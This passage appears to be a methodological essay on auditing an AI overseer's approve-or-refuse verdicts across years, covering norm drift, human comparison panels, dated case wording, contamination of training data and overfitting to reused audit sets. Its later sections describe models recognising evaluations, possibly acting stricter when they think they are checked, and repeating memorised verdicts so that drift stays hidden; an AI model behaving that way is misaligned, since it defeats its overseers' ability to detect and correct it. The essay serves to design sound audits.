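The main argument for keeping the 2024 verdict as the standard is that if the reference answers follow public opinion and public opinion follows the overseer, the audit will never detect drift. This argument draws on Christiano's and Dai's worries, discussed in the first section, about distorted values and wrong but persuasive arguments, though neither proposed freezing verdicts forever. The clearest changes in the offence list also took decades, so when an overseer's verdicts shift a great deal in three years, retraining is a more likely cause than a change in public morals.

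Di Bonaventura and colleagues take the opposite view for hate speech and call for tests that are updated as language changes. The same view is much older in criminal law. Trynes cites Mulvihill and Tumin, who held in 1969 that the legal code should express how the public sees crimes, and Rose and Prell, who in 1955 used "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in people's values and a change in the law. On this view, a fixed standard preserves the mistakes of its time. An overseer held to the judgments of students in 1927 would have to treat adultery as worse than burglary, and few people today would see that as protection against corruption.

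A practical argument also supports this side. Trynes points out that laws out of line with public opinion can weaken people's respect for the law in general. Staff at a company would probably react similarly to an overseer that kept refusing what everyone around them accepted, and would look for ways to avoid it.

A norm can be popular and still be wrong. Thurstone wrote in 1927 that he was measuring how serious people judged offenses to be, and that their judgments might be quite wrong by some objective standard. The same caution applies to the audit. Suppose two overseers each approve 28 requests they used to refuse. The first now lets agents give adults frank advice about contraception, and the second now lets agents secretly read employees' private messages. Many people would call the first change an improvement and the second a corruption, but the audit result would be 28 changed verdicts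 in both cases. The audit can detect that verdicts changed, but concluding that they should have changed requires a moral argument.

Auditors should probably keep the 2024 verdicts on file, unaltered, and adopt a new reference answer only after people have reviewed the case and given their reasons for the change. This resembles the versioned answers for changed facts, except that nobody can look up whether reading private messages has become acceptable, as they could look up which country now has the most people. The people who sign the new answer therefore have to take responsibility for it. Some lag in updating the answers is useful because it gives others time to object.

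### Comparing the overseer with a current human panel

Auditors can at least find out whether the overseer's judgments have changed while people's have not. At each round, they give the same cases to a new panel of people and calculate the share of cases on which the overseer disagrees with the panel's majority.

Suppose that in the invented audit, the 2024 panel approved 84 of the 200 requests, the snapshot approved 80, and they disagreed on 14 cases, a gap of 7%. In 2027 the overseer approves 108. If the new panel approves 106 and disagrees with the overseer on 16 cases, the gap is 8%, and the overseer has changed roughly as much as the people have. If the new panel still approves 84 and disagrees with the overseer on 36 cases, the gap is 18%, and the overseer has changed while the people have not. The overseer's own record is the same in both situations, with 80 approvals in 2024 and 108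 in 2027.

The gap should always be reported with how much the panel itself changed. A steady gap of 7% or 8% may mean that neither the overseer nor the panel moved, or that both moved a long way in the same direction. Only the panel's totals (84 and then 106) show which happened.

Majorities are also unstable on close cases. If 53% of the population would approve a request, a panel of 100 will have a majority against it about a quarter of the time. Auditors should therefore store the share who approved, which also shows whether the overseer disagrees with nearly everyone or with half the panel.

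The panel's make-up matters as much as its size. Trynes reports that women judged both property crimes and crimes against people as relatively more serious than men did, so a panel with more women than the last one could look like a change in norms. Borg found that much of the averaged data came from distinct subgroups, who sorted the offences into sets that they could not compare with one another in seriousness. The overall scale therefore did not necessarily describe the views of individuals. An overseer that matches the panel's average could still disagree with most of its members, so it is worth reporting the gap for each large subgroup too.

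All of this assumes that the panel formed its opinions independently of AI. If three years of AI-written advice have moved people towards the overseer's verdicts, the gap will be small even if the overseer has drifted.

An old experiment shows how easily such influence can occur. In *Influence of Motion Pictures on Children's Attitudes* (1931), Thurstone had children in Mendota, Illinois, compare 13 kinds of delinquency in pairs. About a week later they watched a film about a gambler's life and made the comparisons again. Linacre (2002) reanalysed data from 240 children in *Thurstone Case 5, Rasch, DTF and DIF* and found that "gambler" shifted by far more than chance would explain, while the other 12 kept roughly to their old order. The film was therefore probably the cause, though Linacre adds that it affected attitudes "at least that day". Adults may be harder to sway than children, but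 Thurstone came to doubt that education offers much protection. He wrote in *The Measurement of Value* that any audience will accept any propaganda if it is cleverly planned.

The children's shift was easy to see because the film concerned one item on the list. Years of contact with AI might make people more relaxed about everything AI agents do. Paired comparisons would not detect this change if all the cases in an audit set shifted together, because they only measure cases relative to one another. Approve-or-refuse verdicts would show that the panel had become more lenient, but not why.

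Auditors could start by comparing panel members who use AI heavily with those who hardly use it, but the two groups also differ in other ways, such as age and occupation. A better test would adapt Thurstone's experiment. The panel would judge the cases, a randomly chosen half would read the overseer's reasoning, and everyone would judge the cases again a week later. If only the half that read the reasoning moves towards the overseer, the panel is open to influence, and the size of the shift shows roughly how much one reading can do. The test won't show how far several years of exposure to AI had already moved the panel before it began. The 2024 panel's stored verdicts are the best available check on that, since its members had at least three years' less exposure.

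## When the setting and wording of a case become dated

Stored panel verdicts are a fair comparison only if the old and new panels understood the cases in the same way. Their understanding may differ even if no facts or norms have changed. The Boston Naming Test, in which people name pictured objects, is an example. *Picture naming test through the prism of cognitive neuroscience and linguistics* describes a study in which people aged 75 and over did better than younger groups because the pictures included a yoke, a trellis and an abacus. "Yoke" is still the correct answer, but a young person who misses it may never have learned the word, and the test is meant to detect trouble finding words that people know.

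An audit case can fail in the same way. In an invented case, a manager suspects that an employee has sent the company's price list to a competitor. An AI agent asks permission to have a colleague look through the pages left in the office fax tray. The reference answer is to approve, because the tray is in a corridor where anyone walking past can read the pages. The writers didn't mention this because every office worker they knew had seen a fax tray. A panel member who has only used an online fax service, which delivers to a personal inbox, would picture someone going through private mail and refuse.

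Other judges may understand the setting but react to an outdated term. If the fax case called the employee "Oriental", a judge today might suspect the manager of prejudice and refuse for that reason alone.

In *Experiences of experts in intelligence measurement of South African school learners*, a psychologist reported that some test questions now need a lot of explanation because the context has changed. Explaining a dated question helps the child, but two testers who explain it differently are no longer giving the same test.

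AI overseers probably miss fewer dated references than people do, because their training data include decades of text about offices with fax machines. If so, dated settings distort the human panel's verdicts more than the overseer's, and the gap between the two could widen even if the overseer hasn't changed. Dated details may also reveal to an overseer that a case is a test.

### How many items drift

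Chan et al. (1999), in *What is the shelf life of a test?*, studied the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a set of ability tests for the US military, with data from five points over 16 years. They used item response theory, which estimates how likely a person of a given ability is to answer each item correctly. An item has drifted if people of the same ability find it harder or easier than before, compared with the other items. They found drift in 25 of the 200 items. Items that depended heavily on the meaning of words were more prone to drift than items about skills and principles.

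The tests as a whole were not severely affected. A total score can stay about the same when some items drift, especially if some become harder and others easier. Drift is a bigger problem for auditors because they also look at single cases. In the invented audit of 200 cases, 25 drifted cases would be nearly as many as the 28 extra approvals. The military test took 16 years to accumulate 25 drifted items and the audit covers only three years, but audit cases may drift faster because almost all of them depend on the meaning of words.

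Cases can drift for reasons other than dated wording. Bock et al. found that questions in the College Board's physics test drifted over ten years in directions that matched changes in what American schools taught. For an overseer, the closest parallel is a change in its training, which could alter its verdicts on some cases whose wording is still clear. Auditors who find a drifted case should therefore read it before attributing the drift to its age.

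### A moral test frozen for 25 years

The Defining Issues Test (DIT), published in 1974, is a set of moral dilemmas that its makers deliberately kept unchanged and later had to update. It builds on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who held that moral thinking develops in stages and interviewed people to identify their stage. In *DIT2*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) argue that people can't reliably explain how they reach a moral judgment. Their test therefore has people rate and rank ready-made considerations.

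The original version, DIT1, has six dilemmas. In the best known, Heinz's wife is dying of cancer, he has failed to get a drug for her by other means, and he must decide whether to steal it. After each dilemma, the test-taker reads 12 short questions that someone might consider, rates the importance of each, and ranks the top four. Most of the questions represent one of three ways of thinking:

- Personal interest: what the person stands to gain, and how the act affects those close to them.
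- Maintaining norms: existing laws, roles and institutions.
- Postconventional: ideals and procedures on which a society could agree, such as due process and basic rights.

A few questions are impressive-sounding nonsense, meant to detect people who pick whatever sounds lofty. One in the later version is "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?"

The traditional score, P, gives four points to the question ranked first, then three, two and one, and is the percentage of these points that go to postconventional questions. Someone who ranks such questions first and third on a dilemma gives them six of its ten points, or 60%. A newer score, N2, also counts how far the person rates personal-interest questions below postconventional ones. Test-takers also state whether Heinz should steal the drug, but neither score uses that answer.

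Rest's team kept DIT1 unchanged so that they could compare results across studies. They planned to revise it after a full cycle of research, but that took much longer than they expected, and the test did not change for over 25 years. At the end of that period, one dilemma still treated the Vietnam War as a current event. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT* summarises the dilemma as whether students should take over an administration building in protest. Another item used "Orientals" for Asian Americans.

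DIT2 changed the dilemmas' circumstances but kept what the team regarded as the same moral issues. Heinz became Mustaq Singh, a father in a famine who considers stealing food from a rich man's warehouse. The neighbour who could report an escaped prisoner became a reporter with a damaging story about a political candidate, and the Vietnam protest became a demonstration against US foreign policy. The team dropped one dilemma, apparently the one about hiring a member of a minority, because it contributed less to the test's validity. They discussed drafts, had a graduate seminar take the test and comment on it, discussed it again, and were surprised by how quick the work was.

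Two hundred people then took both versions: 47 ninth graders, 35 new college students, 65 final-year students, and 53 graduate and professional students, most of them in dentistry. The order was random, except for the dentistry students, who had already taken DIT1. Scores on the two versions correlated at 0.71 when each version used its own scoring. When both used N2 and the new checks for careless or fake answers, the correlation was 0.79, about the same as DIT1's correlation with itself when people take it twice.

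To find out what the new dilemmas had contributed, Rest and colleagues also applied the new scoring and checks to the old dilemmas, and the old ones to the new dilemmas. They compared the scores with people's level of education and with their views on civil liberties:

| Dilemmas | Scoring and checks | People kept | Correlation with education | Correlation with views on rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
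| Old | Old | 154 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| New | Old | 154 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Old | New | 183 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| New | New | 192 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The new scoring and checks raised the correlation between test scores and education for both the old and new dilemmas, while changing the dilemmas hardly affected it. Scores on the new dilemmas correlated more strongly with views on rights than scores on the old ones did under the old scoring, but less strongly under the new scoring. Rest and colleagues had expected the new dilemmas to make the test more valid, but concluded that the improvement came from the new scoring and checks.

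Part of the improvement comes from counting more of the ninth graders, who had the lowest scores. The old checks discarded 58% of them, and the new checks only 11%. Keeping them widened the range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. The gain may also be partly chance. The paper reports a t value of 6.72 for the rise from 0.62 to 0.69, but the standard formula for comparing two correlations from the same people gives only about 1.6 with the published figures, which is below the usual threshold for significance.

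DIT1 sorted people about as well as its replacement did, which is still encouraging for auditors who would rather leave old cases alone. But only one of its six dilemmas, the one about Vietnam, had an obviously dated setting, and the comparison used totals across all six. If the Vietnam dilemma had stopped working, the totals might not have shown it.

### Why the correlation is not enough for an audit

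The correlation of 0.79 shows that people who scored high on one version tended to score high on the other. Like paired comparisons, it can't reveal a shift that is the same for everyone. The graduate group's similar published averages, 53.9 on DIT1 and 53.3 on DIT2, don't show whether the new dilemmas draw higher scores, because Rest and colleagues had rescaled N2 to give it the same overall mean and spread as P.

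The rescaling matched averages from two different sets of people. The P average comes from the 154 who passed the old checks, and the N2 average from the 192 who passed the new ones, a group with about twice as many ninth graders. With the same mix of age groups as the 154, the 192 would have averaged roughly 40 instead of 38.

Individual scores differed more. Given the correlation of 0.79 and the published spread of scores, a person's two scores would typically be about nine points apart, nearly the ten-point gap between new and final-year college students on DIT2. Much of this difference is the ordinary noise of taking any test twice. The wide range of ages also raised the correlation, which fell to 0.62 with education held constant.

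A bigger obstacle for an audit is that the DIT scores people's reasons, not their verdicts, so two people who disagree about whether Heinz should steal can get the same P score. The famine story also differs from Heinz's in ways that could change a verdict. The rich man is hoarding food to profit from rising prices, and the family needs so little that he probably wouldn't miss it. Many people might let Mustaq steal but not Heinz. These differences matter little in a test of reasoning, but they would invalidate a comparison of verdicts.

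If the 2024 snapshot approves 80 of the 200 original cases and 108 of the rewritten ones, the rewriting alone produced the whole shift in the hypothetical audit.

DIT2 is now ageing too. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development still lists the five dilemmas from 1999, so they are older than DIT1 was when DIT2 replaced it. In 2023, researchers updated the test's norms (the typical scores of comparison groups) after 14 years. The update keeps the comparison groups current, much as a new panel does for an audit, but it doesn't help a reader who misunderstands a story.

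### What one changed word can do

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested how much a single word can change people's moral judgments. They gave 740 people in the United States 15 short stories, including the trolley problem, in which someone can kill one person to save five. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Each participant saw only one of these adjectives, and half of the participants saw it with "morally" in front.

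Across all the stories, the average rating ranged from 5.45 for "blameworthy" to 5.81 for "wrong". Wording had larger effects for some topics. Adding "morally" lowered disapproval of disgusting eating habits from 4.09 to 3.37, while wording made no detectable difference to stories about deceit or drunk driving. O'Hara and colleagues stress that changes in wording did not move an average across the midpoint of the scale, and conclude that researchers can compare studies that use different terms.

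That is reasonable for comparing averages, but an audit case needs a yes-or-no verdict. On a close case, a shift of 0.7 points could turn a narrow majority for approval into a majority against. The order of the stories had a larger effect than any of these words. People rated the trolley acts at 3.73 when the story about diverting the train onto a side track came first, and at 4.90 when it came last. Auditors who update a case should therefore keep its place in the sequence or, better, present every case in a separate session.

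O'Hara's team changed the question but not the stories. Changing a word in a story can reverse its meaning, as Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) showed with 30 short moral scenarios in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", which people rated −2.94, clearly immoral. When the researchers changed "shame" to "shave", people's rating rose to 0.48, but GPT-4o-mini's barely changed, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also rated closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito almost as immoral as closing it on an elderly neighbour.

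GPT-4o-mini did catch at least one change, as its rating moved more than people's did when copying a classmate's answer sheet became copying notes about the exam. It is also a small, old model, and current overseers would probably notice the mosquito. Still, if an AI judge gives the same verdict on the old and new versions of a case, that doesn't show the two are morally the same, because the judge may have recognised the familiar sentence and missed the change.

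### Two ways to update the fax case

The obvious way to modernise the fax case is to replace the fax with email, since offices now send documents that way. The colleague would then look through the employee's sent mail. Another option is to replace the fax tray with the tray of the office scanner, where people also leave pages after sending a copy. Both versions sound up to date, but only the scanner version keeps the reasons for the reference answer:

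| Question about the case | Fax tray | Scanner tray | Employee's sent mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can already read the material? | Anyone in the corridor | Anyone in the corridor | Only the employee |
| What else would the colleague see? | A few stray pages | A few stray pages | Years of messages, some private |
| Does the search need special access? | No | No | Yes, from an administrator |
| What is the right verdict? | Approve | Approve | Refuse |

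Auditors can also use the table to check a rewrite. Before anyone rewrites the case, the auditors write down the facts that make the reference answer right. People who haven't seen the original then answer the same questions about the rewritten version. If any answer differs, the update has changed something that matters, and the auditors have a new case that needs its own reference answer. If these readers can't answer a question, the text leaves out something the verdict depends on, as the original fax case did.

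The list can miss a feature that nobody thought of, so a second group should judge the cases. Its members need to know both settings, so for the fax case they should have worked in an office with a fax machine. Each version goes to a random half of the group. If 85 of 100 people approve the fax version and 83 of 100 approve the scanner version, the difference is two percentage points, with a margin of error of about ten. A test of this size can't rule out a small change, but it would show a problem with the email version if only 40 of 100 people approved it.

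Matching verdicts would not be enough, because two changes can cancel out. If an editor made the search more intrusive and the evidence against the employee stronger, the same number of people might approve, but for different reasons. The list of facts would reveal both changes.

### Why the overseer may still react to a harmless rewrite

A rewrite can pass this check and still change an AI model's verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a model rewrite, in several ways, 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then judged who was at fault. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites, and both found that every one kept the central moral conflict.

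Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is mostly noise, since repeated runs on the unchanged stories gave different verdicts 4% to 13% of the time. Retelling the story from another point of view, without the forum's jargon, altered 24.3%. Some of these changes might be due to the instructions, which the researchers apparently adapted to each format. In a separate test, moving the instructions or asking for the explanation before the verdict changed the results even more. Auditors should therefore keep the instructions the same when they update the cases.

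*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found stronger effects with a single scenario about insider trading. The researchers varied morally irrelevant details and ran each version 300 times per model. They measured the effect with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the version makes no difference to the verdicts and 1 if it determines them completely. Renaming the manager or a stock gave values of 0.11 to 0.16, while changing the wording and sentence structure gave values above 0.53.

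The amount of changed text could explain the difference between the two results, since the small edits to the Reddit stories changed at most one sentence. Models may also be less consistent than usual on the insider-trading scenario. None of the rewritten cases was out of date, so nobody knows how often a real update would change a current overseer's verdicts.

Until someone measures that, auditors should change as few words as they can. For the fax case, the best repair is probably to add one sentence: "Anyone walking past can read the pages in the tray." This keeps the original wording and states the fact that the writers took for granted. It may also draw the overseer's attention to privacy, so it needs the same check.

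If the repaired case passes, its reference answer still holds, because the reasons for it haven't changed. The snapshot's stored verdict doesn't carry over, because the model might have answered the new text differently. The auditors should keep the original text on file with that verdict and record the date they start using the new version. If offices no longer have anything like a tray of other people's papers, rewording won't help, and the auditors will have to replace the case.

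## When the judges already know the cases

Carefully repairing the fax case achieves little if the judge remembers the case. Judges can come to know cases in three ways. Members of a human panel may have judged them before. An AI overseer may have seen the cases, or the stored verdicts, in its training data. And developers who see the audit results may adjust the overseer until it does well on those particular cases, even if it never sees their text in training.

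The other forms of aging mostly create differences between old and new verdicts, and a false alarm leads someone to reread the cases. Recall of the stored verdicts hides differences instead. Suppose the 2027 overseer in the invented audit would approve 108 of the 200 requests if it judged them afresh, including all 80 that the snapshot approved. If it repeats the stored refusal on half of the other 28, the auditors see 94 approvals. If it repeats all 28 refusals, they see 80, conclude that nothing has changed, and have no reason to reread the cases, even though in daily use the overseer goes on approving requests that the snapshot would have refused.

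### What people remember

Employers and schools often let applicants retake ability tests, so psychologists have good data on how much scores rise on a second attempt. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues (2007), in *Retesting in selection*, combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found an average gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle to about the 60th percentile. Gains were larger when people took the identical test again.

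*Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025), a later review, reports an average gain of 0.37 to 0.42 for identical tests and 0.22 to 0.23 for alternate versions. People can't remember questions they have never seen, so the gain on alternate versions must come from something else, such as better methods or less anxiety. Memory of the particular questions could then explain the remaining 0.14 to 0.20, between a third and a half of the gain on identical tests. But when the alternate version changes only the surface of the questions, people often gain almost as much as on the identical test. So a panel member who knows the fax case would probably recognize the scanner version too.

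Scores stop improving after the third test, according to *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018), which pooled results from 153,185 people. The gains also fade with time, though estimates of how long this takes range from about two to thirteen years (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018, *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests*). Three years between audits may therefore be too short for the gains to fade.

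Evidence from the US Air Force is more reassuring. Members who miss promotion can retake the promotion tests the next year, when 20% to 40% of the questions on the job-knowledge tests are reused. *Evaluation of Criterion-Related Validity and Potential Item Exposure Effects* (Bradley, Dahlke and colleagues, 2019) compared first-time and repeat test-takers over six years. Repeaters answered correctly two percentage points less often. Among people with similar scores on a general aptitude test, repeaters' odds of a correct answer were 1.03 times those of first-timers, so on a question that 50% of first-timers get right, 50.7% of repeaters would.

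The repeaters had all missed promotion at least once, so they may have known less about their jobs, which could hide a benefit from memory. It is fairer to compare reused questions with new ones. If memory helped, the repeaters should have done relatively better on the reused questions, but Bradley and colleagues found almost no sign of this. However, a "reused" question was one that had appeared in any earlier year, so it may not have been in a test that the same person took.

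Another of their results hints that long-serving members remembered some answers, though the analysis wasn't designed to show that. People who had spent longer in the same grade did worse on the job-knowledge tests, but the link was weaker on questions they had seen before (a correlation of −0.09) than on unseen ones (−0.19).

These results carry over to verdicts only in part. Test-takers can look up the right answers afterwards and raise their scores, but panel members have no score to raise, and memory would mostly lead them to repeat their earlier verdicts. Survey research is a closer comparison. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) found that most respondents could not remember their earlier answers after four months or more. Within a single survey, *Memory Effects* (Rettig, Höhne and Blom, 2022) found that people recalled extreme answers better than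 moderate ones, and answers about their behaviour better than answers about their beliefs.

People forget a survey question more easily than a story about a colleague going through someone's papers, so panel members may remember more than these respondents did. If they also remember extreme verdicts better, they will remember the clear cases, where memory changes little, and judge the close ones afresh. Memory is probably a small problem for a panel that meets every three years, and recruiting new members each time removes most of it. Some people will still know a famous case. Anyone who has taken a psychology course, for example, may have discussed whether Heinz should steal the drug. Auditors can ask each member afterwards whether any case was familiar, and count those verdicts separately.

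### Cases in the training data

An AI overseer may retain an audit case indefinitely, and its developers may not know that the case was in its training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test questions get into training data. Developers collect web pages that include a benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its questions. Fine-tuning examples may contain similar questions. Some developers also include test questions on purpose to raise their scores.

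Developers who search their data find few such documents. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open-source language models, describes a search of all the models' training data for questions from 208 benchmarks. The developers looked for runs of eight matching tokens (words or pieces of words) and then checked how far each match extended. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of the documents matched. *FLUX* (2026) reports a lower rate, 243 of about 62 million documents.

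An auditor needs to know the share of test cases that overlap, rather than the share of documents, because one document can contain many cases. The 243 documents in *FLUX* overlapped with 517 test questions, about two each, and a single leaked file could hold an entire audit set. Counting test questions instead of documents gives much higher figures. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites rates from 16% of a well-known benchmark for Llama 2 to over 90% of some benchmarks for GPT-3. This range probably reflects different definitions of a match as well as different data.

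The searches also miss paraphrased or translated questions, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. Its developers searched for 208 benchmarks but removed the matching documents only for the 18 on which they report results. Developers also can't search for an audit set they have never heard of.

An unpublished audit set can still leak through the company's own records. If developers train a new overseer partly on logs of the old one's verdicts, and those logs include an audit, the new overseer learns the audit cases along with the old overseer's verdicts on them. This is worse than a leak of the cases alone, because a model that has seen only the cases still has to judge them.

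Auditors can look for recall by changing the fact that decides a case. If the fax tray stands in a locked office instead of a corridor, the right verdict changes from approval to refusal. An overseer that still approves may be repeating a verdict it has learned, or it may just be reading carelessly, as GPT-4o-mini did with the elder's beard. Auditors should therefore make similar changes to cases the overseer can't have seen. Recall is the more likely explanation if the overseer misses the changes much more often in the old cases.

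### Recognising a test without knowing the case

A model can also work out that it is being tested without having seen the case before, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which nine leading models tried to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Their scores were measured in AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work, the subject of most cases in the invented audit.

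Asking the overseer whether it noticed a test, or reading its explanations, is not enough. According to *EvalDetectBench*, models that don't reason at length before answering mention a test less than 1% of the time, but they may still be aware of it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) therefore examined the internal activity of six models. In each of them, a simple classifier trained on this activity could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. For proprietary models, the paper cites 2025 and 2026 reports from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but notes that they measure different things.

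Awareness of being tested seems to increase with model size. A constant level would matter less, because it would affect the old and new verdicts alike. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) studied models with fewer than 14 billion parameters and found that those near 12 billion reasoned more about being tested and had memorised more of the benchmarks. A snapshot might therefore mistake the audit for ordinary work while its larger successor recognises it as a test. If the successor is stricter when it thinks someone is checking, the audit will understate how lax it is in ordinary work. *EvalDetectBench* doesn't show how often this happens, because it measures whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on that recognition.

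Dated details may help a model recognise a test, since few real requests in 2027 will involve a fax tray. Auditors could check this conjecture by mixing old cases, updated versions and real requests, and asking the overseer which are tests. If it identifies the old versions as tests more often than the updated ones, the dated details are probably the reason.

### When developers learn from the results

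Developers who get the audit results will want to fix whatever the audit found. If they learn that the overseer now approves 28 more requests than the snapshot did, they might retrain it until the count returns to 80. The new version may be stricter in general, or only on requests that resemble those 28.

Machine learning has the same problem with holdout sets, the data that developers keep out of training and use to check the finished model. The check is fair as long as the model doesn't depend on the holdout set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that in practice developers use the set many times and base each attempt on the previous results. The model then depends on the set, and its score there can be too high.

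To put numbers on this for an audit, treat the cases as a random sample of the requests the overseer handles, and each check of a new version as one question about its error rate. An earlier paper, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives the number of cases needed to answer a series of questions to a chosen accuracy. Solved for the error, with n cases and k questions, its results for simple averages are roughly:

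- √(log k / n) if the developers fix all the questions before seeing any answer
- √(k / n), in the worst case, if each question can depend on the earlier answers

With n = 200 and natural logarithms, the first error reaches 0.14 at about 50 questions and the second at four. An error of 0.14 is as large as the whole shift in the invented audit, from 40% to 54%. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how fast the error grows but not its exact size in a real audit.

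A toy example shows why it matters that a question can depend on earlier answers. A developer who knows nothing about the 200 cases submits 100 lists of coin-toss verdicts and learns only how many verdicts on each list match the reference answers. By luck, the best list will match about 59% of the answers. The developer can do better by reversing the verdicts on every list that scored below half, then taking a majority vote of all 100 lists on each case. The result matches about 71% of the reference answers, but would be right only half the time on new cases.

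The coin-tosser is trying to beat the test. Developers who aren't will usually do less damage, but some still occurs in practice. Kaggle, a company that runs data-analysis competitions, scores entries on one test set during the competition and on an unused set at the end. Dwork and colleagues report in the 2014 paper that comparing the two scores frequently reveals significant overfitting to the first set.

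### How much of the result to report

The 2015 paper's remedy is an algorithm, Thresholdout, that reveals less about the holdout set. It compares a model's average result on the training data with its average on the holdout set. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. Otherwise the developer gets the holdout result with random noise added. With n examples in the holdout set, Thresholdout can answer a number of questions that grows exponentially with n, as long as the developer doesn't overfit more than roughly n² times.

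These guarantees suit sets much larger than a typical audit set. If we again leave out constants, simple averages need about 2,000 cases to answer 20 dependent questions to within ten percentage points. A method in the 2014 paper that adds noise to every answer would need about 7,300, and it needs fewer cases than simple averages only after about 7,000 questions.

A simpler result from Dwork and colleagues in 2015 is more useful for 200 cases. If all the answers so far fit into b bits, the chance that the next result is badly wrong rises by a factor of at most 2^b. A pass or fail takes one bit. A count between 0 and 200 takes just under eight, and a list showing which verdicts differ takes 200. For a single question fixed in advance, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) keeps the error within about 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. Combining the two gives the guarantee for a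 question that developers choose after ten rounds of reports:

| What developers learn in each round | Bits per round | Largest error after ten rounds, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 16 points |
| Number of differing verdicts | Just under 8 | 38 points |
| Which verdicts differ | 200 | No useful guarantee |

These are upper limits, and the actual error will usually be smaller. But after only ten rounds of pass or fail, the limit is above the 14-point shift the auditors would want to notice.

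Withholding findings also has a drawback, because developers can't repair a fault that nobody describes to them. Auditors can divide the cases into a practice set, on which they report everything, and a sealed set, on which they report only pass or fail. If a sealed case reveals something dangerous, they should tell the developers at once, even though the case can then no longer serve as a sealed test.

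### Sealed reserves and marker strings

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as common for benchmarks to offer a public set for quick experiments and keep a private one that commercial developers can't freely access. For an audit, the auditors should draw the sealed reserve at random from the same pool of cases as the open set, and store the snapshot's verdicts on both at the start.

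Suppose the auditors split the 200 cases into two halves, and the 2027 overseer differs from the snapshot on 4 of the 100 open cases and 16 of the 100 sealed ones. New facts, changed norms and dated wording should affect both halves about equally, so the 12-point gap, with a margin of error of about eight points, is good evidence that exposure is hiding drift in the open half. With only 100 cases in each half, a five-point gap could easily be chance.

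A sealed case can still age in other ways. Outside experts might notice a dated detail, but auditors can't show them the case without letting more people know it. The seal is also easy to break by accident. If the overseer runs on its developer's servers, the first audit puts every sealed case in the developer's logs. The auditors need either a copy of the model on their own machines or a firm agreement that the developer will delete the records and never train on them.

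Marker strings, which are long random sequences of characters that auditors put in every file containing cases, help when copies of those files leak. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contains it. Auditors should leave the string out of the text they give the overseer, since it would identify the case as a test.

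Marker strings work only if developers cooperate and the string stays with the case. Someone who translates a case or describes it in a blog post will probably leave the string out. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* notes that new benchmarks quickly spread to other repositories, forums and derived datasets, which makes them hard to exclude. Auditors should use marker strings because they take almost no effort to add, but a model that fails to reproduce the string may still have been trained on the cases.

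### Retiring cases after use

Using every case only once would remove most of these problems. This is the standard remedy for adaptive reuse, but Dwork and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive for many purposes. If auditors spread 200 cases over ten rounds, each round has only 20, and the margin of error for an approval rate near 50% grows from about 7 percentage points to about 22. The audit would then probably miss a shift from 40% to 54%. Auditors also can't compare the overseer's verdicts on new cases with earlier ones unless they still have the snapshot or have linked the old and new sets.

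A rule that takes less work is to retire a case when someone who could influence the overseer learns the verdict on it, or when the case turns up in training data. Cases can stay longer if the auditors have reported only a pass or fail for the whole set, and a yearly rotation can replace them gradually. The auditors can then publish the retired cases with their reference answers, so that outsiders can check whether the questions were fair and developers can practise on them. They should first check that no sealed case is a close copy of a published one, because a model that learns the scanner version will be able to answer the fax version too.

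## Telling a changed case from a changed judge

After the exposed cases are retired, verdicts on the remaining cases may still differ for several reasons. Suppose an AI agent at a clinic asks permission to send a patient's test results through a commercial messaging service. The 2024 snapshot refused, and the 2027 overseer approves. The newer overseer may have become laxer, learned that the service now encrypts its messages, absorbed a more relaxed attitude to sharing medical data, or read "messaging service" in a way the writers didn't intend. The case may also be so close that either overseer could have given the opposite verdict on another run. All five explanations fit this pair of verdicts, so the change alone can't show which is right.

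Since the auditors didn't change the text, new facts, norms and word meanings can affect the verdict only through what the overseer learned in training. Auditors still need to separate them, because an overseer that has learned about the encryption needs no correction and a laxer one does. It helps to write the change in the number of approvals as a sum:

change in approvals = J + F + N + R + interactions + chance

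J is the effect of a change in the judge itself, such as a laxer standard or a memory of the stored verdicts. F, N and R are the effects of changes in the facts, the norms and the reading of the case. An interaction is extra change that appears only when two parts change together, for example when a new fact persuades the new overseer but not the snapshot. The sum is only bookkeeping until auditors vary one part and hold the others still:

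| Part | How auditors can vary it |
|---|---|
| Judge (J) | Give the same text to the snapshot and to the current overseer |
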